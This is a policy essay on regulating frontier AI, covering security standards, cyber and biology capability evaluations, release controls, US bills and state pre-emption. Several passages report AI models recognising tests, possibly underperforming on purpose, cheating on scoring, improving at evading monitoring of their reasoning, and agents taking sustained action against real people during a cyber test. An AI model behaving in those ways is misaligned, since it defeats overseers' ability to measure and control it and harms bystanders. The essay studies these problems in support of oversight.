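A company can meet a fixed standard and still be badly protected. In September 2013 an assessor certified that the American retailer Target met the payment-card industry's security standard. About two months later, thieves began stealing its customers' card numbers, and they took around 40 million. Target's security software raised alarms, but staff did not act on them in time.

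OpenAI concluded from its own breach that checking a system's security once is not enough, because staff keep changing the system and can accidentally open new gaps. A list of approved defences may also go out of date quickly when the attacker is a model that improves every few months.

The alternative is a performance-based standard, which sets a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. RAND's security levels are partly performance-based because they are defined by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. The EU code combines both approaches. It lists specific measures but lets developers replace most of them with others that achieve the same aim.

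But performance is expensive to test. To test SL3 realistically, Tarn could pay ten specialists about $1 million to spend several months trying to steal a dummy file. A realistic test of SL5 could cost $1 billion and would need skills that few people outside intelligence agencies have. At that level, an inspector has to rely mostly on specified controls and on arguments about why they should work.

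Containment is awkward to test for a different reason. Tarn could ask its strongest model to break out of an empty copy of the sandbox, but it would need a stronger sandbox around the copy in case the model succeeded. Even if the model failed, its successor might break out.

A sensible standard would fix a few basic rules that are unlikely to go out of date, such as limiting who can copy the weights, blocking unneeded network connections and giving someone the authority to stop a test. Performance tests would show how well those rules work. For example, an auditor could stage a false escape at three in the morning and time how long the company takes to stop the test. A public body would regularly revise the rest of the standard. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies arguing for industry-led standards in the EU, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety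 rules for frontier AI*. These companies know the technology best, but they would also have to pay for any stricter requirement they wrote.

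## Capability evaluations as a duty

A developer needs a strong sandbox to test a model's hacking ability safely, but it can't know how strong the sandbox must be until it has run the test. Governments also want the results, so laws triggered by compute or revenue often require capability evaluations. How useful the results are depends on how Tarn runs the tests.

### The steps of an evaluation

Testers start with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and what they would need from the AI. Suppose Tarn worries that a criminal gang with $10,000 and no skilled hackers might hold a company's data to ransom. The gang would need a model that can break into a network and move through it without expert help, so Tarn should test whether the model can do that, not whether it can answer exam questions about hacking.

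The testers then need a task that resembles the threat but harms nobody. For hacking, they can build a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called The Last Ones, in which a model has to steal data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so testers can see how far a model got even if it didn't finish.

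The next step is elicitation, the work of getting the model's best performance. Testers choose the prompts and tools, fix failures that have nothing to do with ability, and decide how long the model may work. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks and then runs the model on a separate, larger set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The token limit alone can change the result, and an attacker needs money but no skill to raise it. When Folkerts and colleagues (2026) raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, scores on their cyber ranges rose by up to 59%.

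A score also needs a human baseline. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and records how long they take. If the worry is that a model will help amateurs, testers should instead compare amateurs who have the model with similar people who have only the internet.

The last part is a decision rule, which links results to actions. Tarn's might be: "If Tarn-3 takes over the network in any of 20 attempts, we will assume the gang could use it to do so, and strengthen our safeguards." Tarn should write the rule before the test, because afterwards someone at the company could probably find a reason why a single success shouldn't count.

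### Why a failure proves less than a pass

Suppose Tarn-3 can take over the network in one attempt out of 20. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success.

One genuine success shows that the model has the capability, but a string of failures shows only that these testers didn't find it. More attempts make bad luck a less likely explanation for the failures. A model that succeeds 5% of the time, for example, has less than a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row. But all 60 attempts might fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool that a real attacker would have.

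Testers also have to check successes. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which a model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A success in a simulated network also doesn't show that the model would succeed against a real company with a security team.

### The network that was supposed to hold

The strongest recent result comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published the results for the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

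Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI did not plant a route into it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection but no passwords. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research part of the network, which would give them control of the Windows computers there.

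According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts | 15.4 hours | $168 |

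GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a 75% success rate would have only a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. At $168 a run, Tarn's imagined gang could afford 59 attempts if it had a model without safeguards.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and several other conditions also made the attack easier than it might be in real life. The network had automatic protection but no human defenders, an important Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'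 UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. His reading seems fair, because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy but have people watching them.

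GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, yet it had taken part in the real attack on Hugging Face in July. Its failure on the range did not mean it was harmless.

Realistic tests can also hurt people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, reported in August, in which agents took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. AISI had given them internet access because attackers would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most evaluation around 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits make the tests safer, but the tests may miss some of what an attacker could do.

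### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on biological misuse is older and much less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices, run between June and August 2025. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together represent much of the work of making a virus from genetic material.

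The main outcome was whether people completed the whole sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

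So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with those. A trial like this takes months, and developers had already released stronger models by the time the results appeared.

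Faster tests can produce conflicting results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews the system card (the developer's report of test results) for OpenAI's new models. OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. If a legal duty depended on one evaluator's finding, the choice of evaluator could determine whether the duty applied.

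### METR's measurement ceiling

METR tries to put very different tasks on one scale by using the time a skilled person needs for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that METR predicts it will complete half the time. It does not mean how long the model can work alone. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of this form:

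p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks.

To estimate h, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly everything, many different curves fit the results about equally well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator couldn't tell which of two models above that ceiling was more capable. Harder tasks would help, but each takes a professional days or weeks to attempt, and METR generally counts only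 the times of people who succeed.

METR published new results on 20 November and described capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the post's title (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

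AI agents succeed less often at real work than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. With a time horizon (h) of 16 hours and a slope (b) of 1, METR's formula would predict about 84% for a three-hour task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

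METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. How much this matters to a regulator depends on which danger the regulator is trying to prevent. Choosing a research direction is messy, and nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A hacker usually knows at once whether a password worked, so breaking into a network is closer to the tasks METR measures. Naam's criticism is therefore stronger against forecasts of automated research than against the cyber results.

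### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have correctly identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. More recent models may be better at this. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

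A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic found some evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In tests of capability, the concern is that a model might deliberately perform badly. thezvi suspects that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's flat scores in biology, but the model may simply not have improved much.

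A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly weakens reassuring results, which already prove less than alarming ones. It does little to weaken an alarming result, because a model can't fake a network break-in that it is unable to carry out.

Testers can look for signs of deliberate failure in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how the company had trained and tested the model. However, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and an outside tester can't easily check a company's answers without the sort of access an auditor would have.

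### Who decides that a model has crossed a line

Several developers set their own capability thresholds. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing that definition. OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" level for cyber, and at the lower "High" level for the ability to improve AI systems.

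Under that version, an internal safety group advises OpenAI's managers, who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A legal threshold would give the final decision to a regulator or a court, and the company could not relax it in response to a competitor's release.

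| Threshold | Who decides | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI's managers | Its own tests and any outside tests it arranges | Safeguards that OpenAI has chosen |
| Risk levels under the EU code | The developer, supervised by the Commission | Up-to-date tests, usually with outside evaluators | Planned safeguards, and possible fines for breaking the Act |
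| Thresholds under SB 53 | The developer | Whatever its published framework describes | Whatever the framework promises, with fines for breaking it |
| A capability threshold in a statute | A regulator or court | Whatever the law accepts as proof | Duties that the law sets |

A dispute about Anthropic shows why it matters who decides whether a developer has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded, in a report published on 5 November, that its models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR took this to mean Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's range for the speed-up ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, so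 a reasonable person could disagree with her. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

The public can't settle the question. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which McCandlish said could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The company has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but it could presumably withdraw that access. If the threshold were set in law, the regulator could demand the unredacted evidence and keep it confidential.

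### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. Developers that sign the code of practice, which supplies much of the detail, assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must assess the model fully before release and run lighter tests during development, at suitable points that they may define by training compute.

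Under the code, testers should also try as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as a realistic misuser would, and should guard against the model underperforming on purpose. A developer must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or unless it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. If it found none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

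California requires much less. A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets and assesses capability thresholds and how it uses third parties, and must state in the summary of its risk assessments how far it involved outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum number of attempts or standard of elicitation, and a developer could apparently report that it involved no outsiders. The start-up with no revenue doesn't have to publish any test results. New York and Illinois follow the same approach, though from 2028 auditors in Illinois will check whether developers tested as they said they would. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

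### Making results the trigger

Since governments care about capability, they could assign duties based on test results instead of compute. For example, a state could require stronger security from any developer whose model solved Zero Energy. This rule would cover an efficient small model but exempt a large, mediocre one.

It would also reward Tarn for testing poorly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens. If Tarn gave a similar model only 10 million, it might truthfully report 12 failures instead of 12 successes. Koessler and colleagues see the same problem with thresholds based on estimated risk, which may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

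Companies sometimes report alarming results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI decided for itself what the consequences would be, and customers who defend networks will pay for a model that is good at hacking. OpenAI might not be as candid if a rule meant that the same result delayed a product by six months.

Heim and Koessler's approach would require precautions for every model above a compute threshold until tests showed that the model didn't need them. Tarn would then have a reason to test, but not to test well, because a weak test would exempt it from the precautions. The exemption would have to depend on the quality of the test. A regulator could require a realistic budget, let independent evaluators try to beat Tarn's score, and withdraw the exemption if they succeeded. The runs are cheap, at about $2,000 for 12 at the median price. The expensive part is the skilled work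 of building a range, which took AISI five months in this case, and of getting the best from the model.

A named test also goes out of date quickly. Both Astra models solved AISI's hardest range in every run they finished, so passing it no longer separates the strongest models from one another. A regulator would need a supply of new tests and have to keep them secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass or fail them.

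Open-weight models are a partial exception to the problem of incentives. Haigh expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and some may come from developers below every compute threshold, who have no duty to test. A public body could download and test these models without the developer's cooperation. Other people would already have copies by the time it got the results, but it could still warn likely targets.

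## Restricted access and approval before release

When tests show that a model is good at breaking into networks, somebody has to decide who may use it. A government can influence that decision most easily at release, because release is public and has a date. An official who never heard about Tarn's training run will still hear about Tarn-3 when Tarn starts selling it.

Tarn can also undo part of a release as long as it keeps the weights private and runs the model itself. It can close an account, tighten a safeguard or shut the service down within hours. It can't take back what people have already learned from the model, or the answers a rival has collected for distillation. If Tarn publishes the weights, it loses this control, so wrongly releasing a model for download is much more serious than wrongly releasing it as a hosted service.

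Release is a late checkpoint, though, and a rule that began there would not have covered the breach of Hugging Face.

### Four ways to control a release

In a staged release, Tarn offers the model to larger and larger groups, checking for problems before each expansion, until everyone has access. If Tarn instead restricts access to verified users, the limit can be permanent. For example, Tarn might let a hospital's security team use Tarn-3's hacking functions after confirming who they are and which network they defend, and refuse those functions to everyone else.

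A government preview lets officials test the model before the public gets it, so they can warn likely targets or ask Tarn for changes. Tarn is free to ignore their advice. An approval rule bars Tarn from releasing the model until a regulator agrees. It is the only one of the four measures that takes the release decision away from the company.

### Who got the strongest hacking models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a group of large technology and security companies and to several dozen other organisations that build or maintain important software. These companies and organisations could then repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

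OpenAI withheld less of GPT-6 Astra. It released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and planned to extend access within days to paying ChatGPT users and business customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to loosen the limits for more users through a programme called Daybreak.

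Withholding the whole model gives better protection against misuse, because somebody with access to Astra may find a way around its refusals. But it also denies the model to people who want it for harmless work. Both approaches favour large organisations over those like a small water company, which attackers might choose because its defences are poor. Each developer also picked its own users. A law could require developers to publish their selection criteria and hear appeals, without requiring the government to vet every customer.

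### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, MeriTalk reports. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are covered. The order rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

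Thirty days is long enough for some tests. GPT-6 Astra typically took about 43 hours to get through AISI's hardest cyber range, so officials who already had a range set up could repeat the attack many times. A laboratory trial with novices, like the one that ran from June to August 2025, would take too long.

A developer can't tell from its own records whether the NSA's director will choose its model. This does little harm while the preview is voluntary, but it would be a problem if Congress made the preview mandatory and kept the same trigger.

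In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The published parts of that approach, the June preview and the September accord on auditors and internal controls, are voluntary, and neither gives an official the power to refuse a release. A company might still treat a warning from the NSA as a refusal, because the government buys AI services and can cause a developer other problems. If that is how the system works, the United States has approval without a published standard, written reasons or a right of appeal, and a licensing law could add all three.

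### The bills before Congress

Five proposals would go further than the order.

- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Trahan has since reworked it, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three most ambitious bills with formal support from both parties.
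- **The MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced it in the same week as the SAFE draft.
- **The American AI Security Act.** Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November.
- **Anthropic's draft.** The company had been circulating it privately to lawmakers when *Politico* published it on 16 October.

The proposals differ in which developers they cover. The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, and it places heavier duties on larger companies (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The framework behind Anthropic's draft combines a lower compute threshold with a test of AI income or research spending. The American AI Security Act would have the Commerce Department write the rules for "covered foundation models", so Tarn could not tell from the bill alone whether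 it would have to submit Tarn-3.

| Proposal | Who tests | Standard | How the government can stop a model | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a federal licence | No binding safety standard | Emergency order from the commerce secretary | The emergency order can cover it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | Set by the government | The commerce secretary can block release | Testing comes first |
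| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Conditions for a licence | By refusing approval | Approval concerns release |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA's recommendations | Release generally waits until the developer follows them | Review comes before release or deployment |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | None that the department can set | A federal judge must agree | A court order can cover use |

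The proposals disagree most about whether private evaluators can do the testing. Gottheimer told an audience in November that outside testers help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. A government evaluator can compare a model's abilities with secret information about what foreign hackers are trying to do. Private organisations can hire specialists more easily, but somebody has to check their work. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*), and the false pollution readings from Gujarat are good reason to believe him.

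Anthropic's draft also makes it much harder to stop a model. Baker Botts explains that the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim reports that one campaigner found this omission infuriating.

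An official with the power to halt a model could use that power to punish a company that had annoyed the president, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with that fear in mind. Requiring a judge's approval first would help prevent this, but a court could protect the company almost as well by reviewing the order soon after the official issued it. If the danger is real, it is better for the model to stay offline while the court decides.

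The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has a narrower gap. As introduced, it lets the commerce secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A model that lets thousands of people break into hospital networks is dangerous even if nobody has yet planned an attack, but a company could argue that the risk is not imminent without a known attacker.

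The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the five. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, such as an unplanned break-in. It also addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. An inspector could check a limit on inputs such as computing power fairly easily, but a limit on capability growth would depend on measurements that METR already finds unreliable for the strongest models.

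The bill's weakness is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

Anthropic's public position has changed since October. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. He also suggested that a company should perhaps wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, which would make internal use a separate checkpoint. Bullock liked the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted contained none of these proposals. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, the first time it has supported such a requirement at the federal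 level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass, and the Associated Press reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

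### What happens to state laws

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal floor overrides only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling prevents states from going further than Congress did. The difference matters a great deal because California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers and Congress does not.

The first attempt to stop states from regulating AI was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president can't cancel state laws this way, according to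 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration can still discourage a state from passing a law. Utah's HB 286 would have covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required safety plans and incident reports from the largest. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the state's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Both the bill's author and the senate leader were Republicans.

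The FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November Trahan changed the clause to set a minimum that states could exceed, and the SAFE and MONITOR bills would also let stronger state laws survive. Anthropic's October draft would override the states' frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The company's head of federal affairs later said that the wording was "not precise enough" and would change. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that paired a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe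 models*.

Matt Schruers, who runs a trade association for technology companies, argued at a debate in December that companies need one consistent set of rules and that conflicting rules cost small businesses most. In reply, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to freezing state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

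Schruers has a better case against the many state laws on other uses of AI than against the frontier laws, which put their heaviest duties on large companies and have similar wording. If Congress sets a ceiling, it should at least let a federal agency update the rules. Anthropic's draft didn't allow this, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress.

A federal floor would also cause disputes. Suppose a federal law required Tarn to hire a licensed auditor every two years and kept the report confidential. Illinois requires an audit every year and makes Tarn publish a redacted report, but it doesn't license auditors. Each law would be stricter in some respects, and a court might have to decide whether the Illinois law was more protective overall.

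### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

People who want approval before release often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines this comparison and defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step.

A regulator's power to demand tests and its power to refuse a product reinforce each other. A drug regulator probably wants more evidence than the company would have gathered for itself, so the company tests more. The company also has a strong reason to behave well, because it will submit another drug in a few years and makes most of its profit from its newest products. A frontier AI developer is in a similar position, with a new model to submit every few months.

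Other conditions that make the system work for drugs are largely missing in AI. A drug stays the same molecule, so doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. Tarn-3 keeps changing, so a report about last month's version may not apply to this month's. Companies that build products on Tarn-3 may also alter its risks without knowing enough about the model to test it properly.

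Regulators also know roughly what can go wrong with a drug. They can test for liver damage, for example, and estimate how often it occurs. With AI, they may not be able to list the possible harms, let alone estimate the probability of each. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

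A rejected drug usually goes unused and harms nobody, but a rejected AI model can still cause harm. If a regulator rejects Tarn-3, Tarn's engineers can still use the model, and a thief can still steal the weights.

Finally, a drug trial is hard to hide, since it involves registration, hospitals and outside scientists. Tarn can test a model in private, and few officials are able to notice. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, whereas a few hundred people in the world specialise in testing frontier AI for safety. Even the FDA struggles to follow up after approval. Companies promised to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

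Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this makes approval impossible. Some current proposals answer parts of their criticism. A compute threshold identifies the models that need approval. The American AI Security Act would require another review after a "substantial modification", though someone would have to define that term. Congress could license companies as well as models. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters that AI companies would renew every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework does not yet define an AI company.

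A regulator that can't foresee every risk can still test for a short list of known ones. The NSA's reviews would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and AISI has shown that testers can measure hacking ability fairly well. Such a list leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. The problem of the rejected model is a reason to put the checkpoint earlier, as the SAFE AI Act does by requiring tests before internal deployment. Carpenter and Ezell note that a regulator may be able to detect large training runs, at least while few companies can afford them.

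Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make a more basic objection. They argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be, so judging models one at a time will fail and may give reckless companies official approval. They are right that reassuring results prove little, but alarming results are stronger evidence, so a regulator can have good grounds for refusing approval even though it can never be sure about granting it. When it approves a model, it should say that it did not find certain dangers, not that the model is safe.

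### An open rival arrives three months later

Suppose Tarn finishes Tarn-3 on 1 March, and on 1 June a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at hacking. Three months is roughly the average lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models.

If Tarn gives Tarn-3 to vetted defenders on 1 March, they have three months to find and repair flaws. If a 30-day government preview delays their access, they have about two months. If a 60-day review does, the longest the American AI Security Act allows, they have about one. A review that keeps defenders out could therefore do harm, so the law should let some of them start at the same time as the government.

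Holding back Tarn-3 might also delay the rival. If the foreign company needed Tarn-3's public answers for distillation, it could not start until Tarn released the model. If it worked independently, the delay would only use up the time defenders had.

From 1 June, criminals can run the open model on their own hardware, where no company will see what they ask. Keeping Tarn-3's hacking functions from ordinary security staff will then do less to stop attacks but still make defence harder, so Tarn or the regulator should reconsider the restriction. An American approval law could not recall the foreign model. Gottheimer's separate bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. That might protect the officials who use those devices from a tampered model, but it would not stop anyone from using the same model to attack them.

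Restricted access works best against dangers that people can fix in a few months. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, but nobody could develop, test and distribute a new vaccine, so a three-month head start helps much less against biological weapons.

### The regulator misses its deadline

Suppose Tarn submits Tarn-3 to the NSA on 1 March under the American AI Security Act. The first 30 days end on 31 March, and the extension ends on 30 April. If the NSA has not finished by then, Tarn may release the model.

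This rule stops an understaffed agency from accidentally blocking the industry, or a hostile one from blocking a company by doing nothing. But it also rewards Tarn for answering questions slowly. The law could fix that by stopping the clock until Tarn replies. A harder problem is that if several developers submitted models in the same month, the NSA might have to let one through unexamined.

Under a strict licensing rule, Tarn would instead have to keep waiting if the agency did not respond. The public would be safer from Tarn-3, but perhaps only until the open model appeared in June, and Tarn would lose sales through no fault of its own. This problem doesn't arise under Anthropic's draft, because the government has to go to court to stop a model, so the agency's failure to act would not block a release.

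Deadlines can also make decisions worse. In 2008 Carpenter and two other researchers reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data. If the finding is right, officials trying to meet a deadline may approve a product without examining it properly.

A better rule would let Tarn go ahead after the regulator missed its deadline, but only with a release that Tarn could undo. After 60 days without an answer, Tarn could offer the model on its own servers, first to vetted users and after a further period to the public, while the review continued. It could not publish the weights until the regulator had finished. If the NSA found something alarming in May, Tarn could still switch the model off.

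## Objections to regulating what a system could do

If a regulator refuses to approve Tarn-3, Tarn loses a product that has not hurt anyone. Requiring Tarn to report or to hire an auditor also burdens it because of what its model might do. The case for regulating by observable facts assumes that a government can legitimately impose such burdens before any harm has occurred. Critics reject this assumption for different reasons, and a strong objection to licensing may be a weak objection to reporting.

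### The maker of a general-purpose tool

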